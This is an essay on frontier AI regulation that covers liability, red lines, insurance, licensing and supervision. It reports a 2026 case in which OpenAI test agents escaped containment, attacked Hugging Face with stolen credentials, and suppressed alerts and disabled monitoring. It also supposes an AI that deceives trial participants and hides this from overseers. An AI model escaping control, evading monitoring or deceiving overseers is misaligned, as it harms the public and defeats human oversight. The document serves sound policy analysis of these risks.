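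American inspectors used to check meat by looking at it and smelling it, which does not reveal bacteria. Since the late 1990s, each processor has had to write a plan that identifies the hazards at every stage of production and the points where the processor can control them. It must set a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature, check that the limit is met, and correct any failure. The government does not approve the plan in advance, but inspectors can read it and the processor's records.

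Compliance was poor at first. The US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000–01 and found significant violations in 44, nearly all of which had an incomplete hazard analysis. The department had inspectors in every plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was adequate. Fish processors, which the Food and Drug Administration regulates, saw an inspector once a year, and about half the time the production line the inspector had come to see was not running.

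Food nevertheless seems to have become safer. Salmonella contamination fell by roughly 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product, and illness from seven kinds of bacteria fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these comparisons do not rule out other causes, and their Massachusetts case has the same problem. The state required factories to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, though not to carry out the plans, and reported that toxic emissions fell 87 percent during the 1990s. But many other New England states without a comparable law also beat the national average.

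A frontier developer required to write and follow a safety plan would be in much the same position as a meat processor. The duty can guarantee that the plan exists, that somebody has considered the hazards, and that investigators can compare the plan with what the company did, but not that the plan is adequate. A firm's expertise helps it find hazards that an inspector would miss, but also helps it leave them out of the plan.

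Food regulators also had two advantages that AI regulators lack. A processor that sets a cooking temperature can rely on established knowledge of what kills bacteria, but an AI developer has no comparable figure for, say, how often a model may resist its operators' instructions. Officials could also test meat for Salmonella to check whether the plans worked. Chemical safety is a closer parallel, because no laboratory test can show that a chemical plant will not explode. American rules for these plants require similar plans, and industry and unions support them, but there is less evidence that they prevent major accidents.

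### Starting with principles and moving to rules

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that governments begin mainly with principles, which are broad duties such as making frontier systems safe and secure, and turn more of them into specific rules as knowledge improves. A rule might name the exact procedure for testing a model. Governments could write some requirements as rules immediately. The researchers also recommend that regulators and outside experts closely monitor how developers comply, and that governments urgently build up their own expertise.

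This advice rests on seven assumptions, which Schuett and colleagues list openly:

- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still in their infancy.
- Developers are best placed to invent better practices.
- Developers' interests do not match the public's.
- Regulators have limited expertise and access to information.
- Regulators are nevertheless better at judging what a company does than at writing detailed rules.
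- Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

They add that anyone who rejects these assumptions may have reason to prefer more rules from the start. Most of them seem reasonable, and the last is plausible for companies with large legal departments. The sixth matters most, and the meat inspectors show how it can fail. They could check whether a plant followed its plan, but many didn't know enough microbiology to judge the plan itself. Regulators who cannot judge a developer's safety practices will have to accept them, and then a law made of principles becomes self-regulation. This is roughly what happened under the 1838 steamboat Act. A regulator with little expertise may do better with a few crude rules that its staff can enforce.

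Toner and Fist proposed a similar sequence for evaluations in 2023. They thought it premature to write particular tests into law, since experts had not agreed on a set. They suggested that developers should first report the tests they were already running, and that regulators should later turn the best of these into requirements. This gives the regulator useful information from the first day. But the second step may never come, because companies will have adapted to the looser regime and may resist change. A legislature could guard against this by giving the first law an expiry date, as Parliament did with the Alkali Act.

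### When is a red line bright?

Others want to begin with prohibitions. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* appeared in September 2025 with signatures from more than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations. It urges governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. A red line here is a limit that nobody may cross, whatever the benefits.

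The difficult part is making a red line verifiable. Some red lines concern what people do with AI, such as a ban on a particular use, and investigators can often check these without testing a model. Others concern what the model itself does or could do, and these are bright lines only if someone can tell that a model has crossed them. For example, there are at least three ways a treaty could say that AI systems must not copy themselves onto other people's computers.

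| Wording | How someone could show a breach | What could escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| A model must not copy itself to outside computers | Find the copy, or a record of the transfer | A copy that nobody finds |
| A model must not be able to copy itself | Run a test in which it succeeds | An ability that the testers failed to bring out |
| A developer must not give a model access to the files that contain it | Inspect the access settings and records | A model that breaks into the files |

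Under the first wording, a breach is clear once someone finds a copy, but that is too late to prevent the copying. The second could prevent the harm, but it depends entirely on evaluations. Testers can prove a breach by succeeding, but their failure proves little because better testers might have succeeded. An unchanged model could therefore go from legal to illegal as testing improves. The Delaney clause's zero limit became stricter in a similar way, as chemists learned to detect smaller traces. The third wording is the easiest to enforce because it governs the developer's conduct. However, it is a proxy, and it protects people only if access settings keep the model in place.

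Red lines about weapons also depend on questions of degree. Even a good encyclopedia helps a little, so applying a ban on models that "meaningfully help" someone build a biological weapon requires measuring how much a model adds to what people could do without it. Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 RAND study in which researchers played attackers planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little appreciable difference to their plans. The exercise required teams of experts, and its result applied only to the models and methods of the time. A court applying the ban would have to decide how much help was too much, just as it would under a standard.

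Vague red lines may still be useful. Governments can agree that an outcome is unacceptable before they agree on how to detect it, and most companies would probably avoid crossing a line if they could see they were approaching it. A treaty could put the burden of proof on the developer, which would make the red line enforceable without a reliable evaluation but would also ban any harmless model whose developer could not prove it harmless.

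## Can lawsuits deter an AI catastrophe when no safety standard is agreed?

Even without an AI statute, tort law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care not to harm the public, and people who suffer harm can sue whoever caused it. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical company whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm. The worm escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines, and the company may have to pay because it contained the worm carelessly. The prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to take precautions, and no official has to define a safe model in advance. But a court may have to define one afterwards, and if the disaster is large enough, the company will not have the money to pay for the damage.

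### What a negligence claimant must prove

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have, that this caused the injury, and that the law compensates injuries of that kind. The lack of an agreed safety standard matters most when the court decides whether the defendant took enough care. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while nobody was aboard. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, $B$, with the probability of the accident, $P$, multiplied by the loss, $L$. Skipping the precaution is negligent if

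$$B < P \times L$$

Strictly, $P$ should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

Suppose a precaution that costs $20 million would remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is $100 million, so a reasonable developer takes the precaution. If the chance is only 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $10 million and the developer may skip it. The break-even probability is 1 in 50,000. Nobody can tell these probabilities apart for a frontier model, and each side could probably find an expert to defend the figure it needs. Judge Learned Hand, who set out this formula in a case about a barge, acknowledged the weakness two years later. He wrote that of the three quantities, the burden of care, the probability of harm and the size of the loss, only the burden could ever be estimated in numbers, and that often even this was impossible.

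In practice, courts rely heavily on what other companies do. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges treat a failure to follow an industry's safety customs as strong evidence of negligence, and may treat the breach of a safety statute as conclusive. If four of the five leading developers test hacking skills on computers with no internet connection, the fifth will have trouble explaining why it did not, even though nobody has calculated the probability of harm, $P$. Custom is a decent proxy for reasonable care if companies adopted the practice because it works, but it protects careless defendants if they adopted it because it was cheap.

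Courts can find a company negligent even if it followed industry custom. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radio to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole trade may be slow to adopt a precaution it ought to take. The decision was fairly easy because radios were cheap and storm warnings were plainly useful. To find the whole AI industry careless, a judge would need similar confidence in a safeguard that no developer uses, and would again have to estimate $P$, the probability of harm. Expert witnesses may be little help, since many leading researchers have professional and social ties to the companies.

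Proving causation may be just as hard. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved. Claimants usually also have to show that the harm was foreseeable, and developers have made this easier by warning publicly about how people could misuse their models.

### What strict liability removes and what it leaves

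Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply this to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town or keeping wild animals. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues for extending it to AI. Weil argues that strict liability is easier to apply than negligence because the court does not have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. It also gives developers a reason to look for new precautions, whereas negligence holds them liable only for ignoring established ones. This second advantage is important for AI because it has so few established precautions.

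Even under strict liability, the claimant has to prove causation and damage, and the defendant has to be able to pay. The rule also needs a limit. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026), Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. Hardly anyone would make the developer pay for that, so supporters of strict liability tend to confine it to abnormally dangerous capabilities. An ability to attack a power grid unaided would presumably qualify, but it is less clear whether an ability to find flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code, would. Ramakrishnan argues that a court can sort these only by asking how much risk each one adds. If that is right, strict liability removes the need for measurement at the duty stage, but courts still need it to decide whether strict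 liability applies.

Existing legal doctrine also limits this kind of liability. Judges generally refuse to impose it on people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, and the current American restatement of tort law excludes activities in common use. A legislature could override both limits, but judges probably won't do so on their own.

In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil also argues that some AI failures may come from behaviour that nobody knows how to predict or prevent. A claimant then cannot show negligence by pointing to a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless. In terms of Hand's formula, the precaution is to hold the model back, and the burden is whatever the public and the company lose by waiting. If that burden is $2 billion, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss does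 not justify the delay, because the expected loss is only $100 million. A 1 in 100 chance does, because the expected loss is $10 billion. Ramakrishnan seems to have the stronger legal argument, but he concedes that courts sometimes dismiss such claims because they feel unqualified to judge them. Under his approach, a claimant does not need to identify a known safeguard, but the court still needs an estimate of the probability of harm.

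The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares the two systems more generally, using four factors: whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm it might cause, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. Liability benefits from the fact that companies usually know more than regulators, and that courts cost nothing until somebody sues. Regulation is better if the harm could exceed the company's assets, or if victims cannot trace the harm to its source. Shavell concludes that governments will often want both. AI developers know more about their models than officials do, but this advantage is smaller than it looks, because developers are also guessing about catastrophic risk and can only respond to the risk as they see it.

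The biggest problem is the limit on what a company can pay. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a company has assets of $5 billion and can choose among three safety programmes. If it does nothing, there is a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cost $200 billion. The last two columns of the table below add the cost of each programme to the expected loss, counting the whole loss for society but only $5 billion for the company.

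| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total expected cost to society | Total expected cost to the company under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

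The comprehensive programme is best for society, but a company that cares only about money picks the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the company a better incentive, because a careful company can avoid liability altogether. The figures support this only in part. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the company spends $50 million and has no liability, which is better than the $60 million it expects to lose with the basic one. Under Hand's formula, however, reasonable care means the comprehensive programme, since spending another $150 million prevents $800 million of expected loss. If a court insists on that standard, the company compares $200 million with $60 million and returns to the basic programme, so in this example the lower standard produces more safety than the one Hand's formula supports.

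Companies respond to other things too, including their reputation and their managers' wish to keep their jobs. Ramakrishnan also points out that a general counsel can argue for more testing because it could give the company a defence in court. This effect is plausible but hard to quantify.

### Charging for the catastrophe that nearly happened

Weil accepts that courts cannot collect damages after a catastrophe, because the company would be bankrupt or the legal system itself might have stopped working. He proposes that courts collect earlier, when an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more, by adding punitive damages for the larger risk.

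He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial. It has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. The drug injures 100 of them, with damages of $100,000 each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. That is an expected loss of $2 billion, so each of the 100 injured people receives another $20 million.

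An award of that size makes the developer pay for the full risk only if a near miss is certain to happen and to end in a successful lawsuit. Otherwise it has to be larger. If $q$ is the chance of a near miss that leads to an award, $p$ the chance of the catastrophe and $L$ the loss, the award $A$ must satisfy

$$q \times A = p \times L$$

A 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss is an expected loss of $1 billion. If the chance of a linked near miss, $q$, is 1 percent, the award has to be $100 billion. If the jury has misjudged the chance of the loss by a factor of ten, the award should have been $1 trillion (for a true chance of 1 in 1,000) or $10 billion (for 1 in 100,000). Errors in $q$ matter just as much, because halving $q$ doubles the award.

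Weil answers that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of its size, and that juries will be better informed than regulators because they will have seen how a particular system failed. He is right that regulators need estimates, but they can often manage with cruder ones. An official deciding whether to require the $20 million precaution only has to know whether the risk is above or below 1 in 50,000, while the jury's award changes with every change in the estimate. The jury would learn from a failed clinical trial that the system lies, which is useful, but not how often such a system would go on to cause a trillion dollars of damage.

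American law also restricts punitive damages. Courts award them only for malice or recklessness, which Weil admits claimants could rarely prove. He thinks state courts or legislatures could change that requirement. They would find it harder to change the constitutional limits on the size of awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be acceptable, and the clinical trial award is 200 times the compensation.

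Weil acknowledges that his scheme works badly if catastrophes come without warning shots (smaller accidents that reveal the danger), because developers would then never expect to pay. It also fails if the cheapest ways of preventing small accidents do little to prevent large ones. For example, a developer might train a model not to deceive trial participants without removing its underlying tendency to deceive. Weil sees no strong reason to expect either problem, but he doesn't rule them out.

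Insolvency is also a problem again here, because an award of $100 billion could bankrupt a developer. Weil proposes compulsory insurance to address this. Ramakrishnan adds that a company that already expects a ruinous judgment has little more to lose, and may speed up development in the hope of earning enough to survive.

Any liability also gives companies a reason to hide small incidents and to avoid looking for risks. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying for AI, because society depends on the developers to discover the risks. Strict liability removes one motive for ignorance, because claimants no longer need internal documents to prove carelessness. But Weil's awards would give companies more reason to hide accidents, since a company that could owe $2 billion for a $10 million accident would have a strong incentive to settle quietly before a jury hears about it. Ramakrishnan suggests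 extra damages for companies that fail to investigate or disclose harm, but doubts that any change to liability rules can fully remove the incentive to do so.

### Centrepiece or stopgap?

Weil's essay replies to van der Merwe and colleagues, who see tort law as a stopgap until proper regulation arrives and a useful supplement afterwards. If they had to pick one, they would choose regulation, partly because causation is hard to prove, companies can pay only so much, and courts are slow. Claims can take years or even decades, and most end in settlements that create no precedent. They also worry that the companies most eager to release models may be those that most underestimate the danger, since the threat of damages deters only people who think they might have to pay.

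Weil agrees that judges would move too slowly and wants legislatures to set the rules early. He argues that the expectation of liability changes behaviour, even before the first judgment. Compulsory insurance would deal with overconfidence, because an insurer would have to agree that the risk is tolerable. He also thinks regulators are badly placed to write detailed rules for a technology that the companies understand better, and that some of their rules would be too strict and others too lax.

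Much of this disagreement depends on whether anyone knows of precautions worth requiring. It seems perverse to wait for someone to be hurt before enforcing precautions that officials can already name. If they can't name any, Weil's case for making developers search for them is strong, at least for harms small enough to survive. Ramakrishnan's views have shifted with the technology. In September 2024 he wrote that prescriptive regulation might be premature and that the country should build on tort law instead. By 2026 he thought dangerous capabilities were emerging, and he called for outside parties with legal power to check developers' work before harm occurs.

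### Letting the malfunction speak for itself

Some accidents suggest carelessness without expert evidence. If a barrel of flour falls from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the jury may infer that somebody in the warehouse was negligent. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". Congress used a similar presumption against steamboat owners in 1838. Ramakrishnan proposes a version for AI, in which a claimant who shows that a model clearly malfunctioned could take the case to the jury without other evidence that the developer was careless. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

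He offers several ways to define a malfunction. The model might do something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, such as fraud. It might violate a clear expectation of safety, as when a chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself. Or it might go against the developer's specific intentions. A jury can apply any of these definitions to a transcript without a benchmark score or an agreed safety standard. They would also help claimants who cannot find an independent expert willing to testify against a leading AI company.

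Ramakrishnan's doctrine suits conspicuous misbehaviour better than misuse, where the model may have worked as designed. A model that correctly answers a skilled virologist's question has not malfunctioned, even if the virologist is a terrorist. Under the stronger version of the doctrine, the developer would also have to show what reasonable care was, so its defence would still depend on measurement. But the doctrine would shift the burden of that uncertainty to the developer, which has the most information.

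The European Union has put something similar into legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects whether or not they were careless. A court must presume that a product was defective in any of three situations:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to produce;
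- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

Once a defect is established, the court must also presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

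The directive has limited reach. It compensates individuals for death, injury, and damage to their property or data, but gives companies no claim of their own. It does not cover a model that the developer has never put on the market or into service. Manufacturers can also avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence. An AI developer could use it by arguing that evaluations were too immature to reveal the defect. The developer would have to prove that even the most advanced science could not have found it, so showing that it had not looked would not be enough.

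### Insurance, caps and immunity

Compulsory insurance is meant to make a developer pay for risk from the day it deploys a model. Weil would raise the required cover as models gain potentially dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy a model unless it found affordable insurance or raised enough capital to cover itself. He calls this a hybrid of liability and regulation, and it is close to a licensing system run by underwriters. The underwriters would need estimates of the risk, as they would in the scenario exercises that Carpenter and colleagues proposed. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that insurers may find catastrophic AI risk impossible to price, and that they normally insist on a maximum payout. If the law required more cover than anyone would sell, it would in effect ban the model unless the developer could cover itself.

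Congress faced this problem with nuclear power. In the 1950s private insurers would offer reactor owners no more than $60 million of cover, and companies refused to build without protection from larger claims. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required owners to carry that much insurance, added $500 million from the government and capped total liability at the sum of the two. Congress could set the $60 million requirement without knowing the odds of a meltdown because it was based on how much cover insurers would sell. Today reactor owners fund the scheme themselves. They insure each plant, and after a large accident they would all pay into a shared pool, for total cover of about $16 billion.

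Weil thinks this is the wrong model for AI. A cap ensures that some money reaches victims, but it spares the company from paying for the worst losses, the ones he most wants it to worry about. He leaves open whether the bargain suited nuclear power, where regulators at least know how to make plants safe. Nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. The shared pool may be more useful to copy. Companies that have to pay for one another's accidents have a reason to monitor one another, though they might also agree to keep quiet.

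In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier AI* (2025), Dean Ball proposes that governments authorise private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers that choose to join. In exchange, a certified developer would be protected from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. Governments would oversee the certifiers and could withdraw their authority. Developers would get legal certainty, and specialists could update the standards faster than a legislature could.

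If the tests behind the certificate are poor, the public gives up its right to sue and gets little in return. The certifiers would also compete for business from the companies they judge, much as steamboat inspectors did under the 1838 Act. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that conditional immunity removes the reason to do more than the standard requires, and may freeze safety practices while they are still immature. Under liability without immunity, a later court could still decide that the standard was too low.

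### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

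The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of AI agents that lasted about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while experimenting with its models, and that for weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. It also told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), adds that about 1,200 agents took part in a message board, and that about 700 of them went on to join the attack and carried out roughly 17,600 separate hostile actions.

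OpenAI responds that California is singling it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman told Boone that the company had published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions.

Bonta bases the case on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers substantial and unreasonable interference with rights the whole community shares. He does not rely on negligence. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the ten counts in Florida's own suit over ChatGPT include negligence, gross negligence and strict liability as well as public nuisance. A Florida court that reaches the negligence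 claim will have to decide what a careful developer would have done.

California's deception claim depends less on a technical standard than its other claims do. Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in well-fortified environments. A court can compare those assurances with what the company did. Headwaters Wire reports an allegation that OpenAI failed to build the continuous monitoring system that its own Preparedness Framework called for. If that is true, OpenAI fell short of a standard it wrote itself, and the court does not have to decide whether the standard was a good one. The drawback is that other companies may respond by promising less.

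Public nuisance is harder, because deciding what is "unreasonable" requires some weighing of harm against usefulness, much as Hand's formula does. This is fairly easy for the attack itself, since breaking into a company's servers is a crime when people do it, and the attack would count as a malfunction under any of Ramakrishnan's definitions. Bonta also argues that OpenAI's testing endangers any computer connected to the internet, including critical infrastructure. The court would need some idea of how likely a worse attack is to judge that wider danger. OpenAI's argument that all the laboratories face the same problem is partly an appeal to custom. It may make the company look no more careless than its rivals, but it also makes the danger look foreseeable.

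The state may be better placed to sue than Hugging Face, because a public prosecutor using the Unfair Competition Law does not have to prove that a particular victim suffered a compensable loss. Ramakrishnan discusses a model that repeatedly enters someone's database and does no tangible damage but forces the owner to spend heavily on investigation and protection. Citing a 2003 California decision, he concludes that existing tort law offers no remedy. Product liability would also fit poorly, since OpenAI was testing these models and had not sold them, and the European directive would exclude a company's claim.

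If California wins, the judge will have to say what OpenAI must change. If the order only required "adequate safeguards", OpenAI could hardly tell whether it was complying, because people would disagree about what is adequate. The judge could instead forbid the company to run models without their usual safeguards on any machine that can reach the internet, or require it to report each loss of control within three days. Officials could check compliance with either order without measuring how dangerous a model is. Such orders would not make the models safe, and someone would eventually have to decide when to lift them.

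The penalties look small beside the risks that Weil wants to price. According to Headwaters Wire, California seeks up to $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation. Even if a court counted all 17,600 hostile actions as violations, which is far from certain, the penalties would total $88 million. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices at issue, which could be worth much more. Neither sum would be tied to the expected cost of a catastrophe.

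The attack is close to what Weil means by a near miss. More than 80 losses of control make it less likely that a catastrophe would come without warning. With that many incidents, a jury could begin to estimate how often near misses happen at OpenAI, but it would still be guessing about the chance of something far worse.

The case also gives some support to the fear that liability discourages candour. Bonta quotes OpenAI's disclosures against it, including an October report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. He also accuses the company of withholding details of other incidents and answering his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. A rival's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it is safer to publish less, but the rival could follow that advice only where the law does not require disclosure.

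## Can regulators license and supervise the company instead of the model?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, so a law requiring a safety test before each public release would not have stopped them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same point about outside testers, who until recently often saw only the final version of a model, though the trouble had started much earlier. Apollo sells model testing and would benefit from wider access. But California's complaint also supports looking beyond the released model, because it concerns missing safeguards and unheeded warnings, which are failings of a company. Entity-based regulation places duties on a developer based on the developer's own characteristics, usually its size or spending, regardless of which models it is building.

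### A trigger that an accountant can check

Dean Ball would shield certified developers from some lawsuits, and Ketan Ramakrishnan would build on tort law, but they agree on whom a safety statute should cover. The sample wording in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Only research aimed at models that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks counts, which excludes work on a bank's fraud detector. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and a legislature could choose another or count only spending on computing.

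Accountants would disagree about borderline cases, such as whether designing a chip counts as AI research, but this hardly matters for the leading developers. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which run for years.

The usual alternative is a compute threshold. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, set its threshold at 10^26 operations. That same month, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and a much smaller model called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold, even though it beat many leading models at mathematics and programming. A spending trigger would presumably have covered both models, because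 it covers OpenAI. It also spares officials most of the work of counting compute.

A company could try to avoid regulation by dividing its research among subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. American law already has ways to deal with this, such as the tests for common control in banking regulation. Splitting would also be easier to spot than it is among bank customers, who can hide among millions of others when they split a payment to stay under $10,000. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, so a regulator would notice if one of them split up.

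A law could instead apply to any developer whose model turns out to be dangerous. But it is hard to tell which models are dangerous, and developers would have a reason not to test theirs, since finding a dangerous capability would bring them under the law. A spending threshold avoids this incentive because a company can't reduce its spending by not measuring it. The incentive may return later, though, if the law punishes a company for what it reports.

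### Risks that belong to no single model

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with two regulated industries, pharmaceuticals and finance. American drug law applies mainly to products. A drug takes years to develop, and once a batch has left the factory, the manufacturer can do little to make it more dangerous. Much of financial law applies to institutions, because a bank provides its services continuously and a failure in its procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. A chatbot that a company runs on its own servers resembles a bank account, since the company can change the model, its filters or the software around it at any time. A model whose files anyone can download is more like a drug, except that the user can alter it.

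Some risks arise from the company as a whole rather than from any one model. A foreign government might steal a poorly guarded algorithm from a developer and use it to build powerful models of its own. An employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. A developer might quietly abolish the internal committee meant to restrain it, or use an unreleased model in the financial markets. Models can also be dangerous in combination. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a company owns a very capable agent that has no secret information about pathogens and a weaker model that does. Testing each model separately might reveal nothing alarming, even though the two together could do serious harm.

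Placing a duty on the company also avoids having to decide when an update becomes a new model, which is a major problem for model licensing. The developer can report at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or running, and separately on any major decision it makes between reports.

All this concerns who the law covers and how far its duties extend, but Ball and Ramakrishnan do not specify what those duties should be. They mention options ranging from publishing information to the constant inspection that nuclear plants receive, and say they may disagree about which to choose. They also accept that regulating the company will not make it easier to detect new capabilities or measure the risks.

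### Three things called licensing

People use the word "licensing" for arrangements that need very different evidence.

| Arrangement | What the government decides | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Whether it has the required information | A complete and truthful filing |
| Permission for a company | Whether this developer is fit to do the work | Its ownership, finances, security, staff and past conduct |
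| Approval of a model | Whether this model is safe enough to train or release | Tests of the model, or a forecast |

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a national register of the most advanced models. A developer would report the model's parameter count, the compute and data used to train it, the tests the developer ran, and the dangers it knows about. It would not have to run any particular test or meet any standard. The government would keep the information confidential and penalize fraud and omissions. When Hadfield and two colleagues first suggested this in 2023, they set the threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. They chose it because the government lacked knowledge of models beyond that level, and they did not claim that danger began there.

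Registration has more effect if buyers have to check it. A business buying an AI service would have to confirm that the model is registered, just as employers already have to confirm that a new worker has the right to work. Suspending the registration could then quickly cut off lawful commercial use. Officials can suspend a registration over a false filing without testing the model. But if they suspend it because the model is dangerous, they are in effect deciding which models to approve.

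Licensing a company is like licensing a surgeon, who can then operate without getting approval for each operation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that governments allow only developers who accept oversight to train potentially risky systems, and that access to the newest chips could depend on joining the scheme. A regulator can reject a company with hidden owners or poor security without assessing its next model. But it may also license a careful company that later builds a dangerous model.

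Approving each model is the most demanding option. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes a system based on the American regulators of aircraft, drugs and nuclear power, which require companies to demonstrate safety through extensive testing first. AI developers would have to make a safety case before starting development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for something similar in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wants qualified outsiders to test models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, and a government agency to have the power to block or withdraw a model if the risk is unacceptable.

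A test of a model can be precise and still miss the danger. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) describe a Chinese standard for generative AI that requires one bank of at least 500 questions the model should refuse and another of at least 500 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions sampled from the first bank and at most 5 percent of those sampled from the second. Any official could apply this test, but a refusal rate reveals little about whether the model, running as an agent, would break into a computer network.

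### What an examiner can check from inside the building

Bank supervisors have long worked inside the banks they oversee. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, supervisors' wages come from the state or a levy, so a bank cannot stop them when it dislikes the supervisors' findings. Supervisors can start with a question or a letter, then freeze a product, block a dividend or make the bank raise more capital, and finally withdraw its licence. They use the milder powers a thousand times for every time they withdraw a licence.

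An examiner at an AI developer could settle many questions without testing a model:

- Who can copy the model's files, and do the logs record it when they do?
- Does the safety team have the staff and computing that the company announced?
- Does monitoring cover every agent that runs inside the company?
- Did the company run the tests it promised, and did it do so before making the decision that depended on them?
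- What happened after each alarm, and who decided to carry on?

An examiner can find the answers in payrolls, access settings and records. Those answers would have been useful at OpenAI, where engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An examiner might also have misjudged the traffic, but one with the power to demand a written explanation would have made it harder for the company to leave the matter for two months.

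In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, recommended that outside assessors begin with a few subjects: the monitoring of agents inside the company, those agents' security controls and permissions, and the models' alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend). An examiner can inspect monitoring and permissions much as a bank examiner inspects the controls on a trading desk, but judging alignment requires the immature science that supervising the company was supposed to avoid.

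Banking is also a less reassuring precedent than it may seem. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, had raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but it never took the most drastic step, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Bank examiners who suspect trouble can at least point to a ratio, because banks must hold a set amount of capital against possible losses, but examiners have no such number for showing that an AI company's precautions are too thin.

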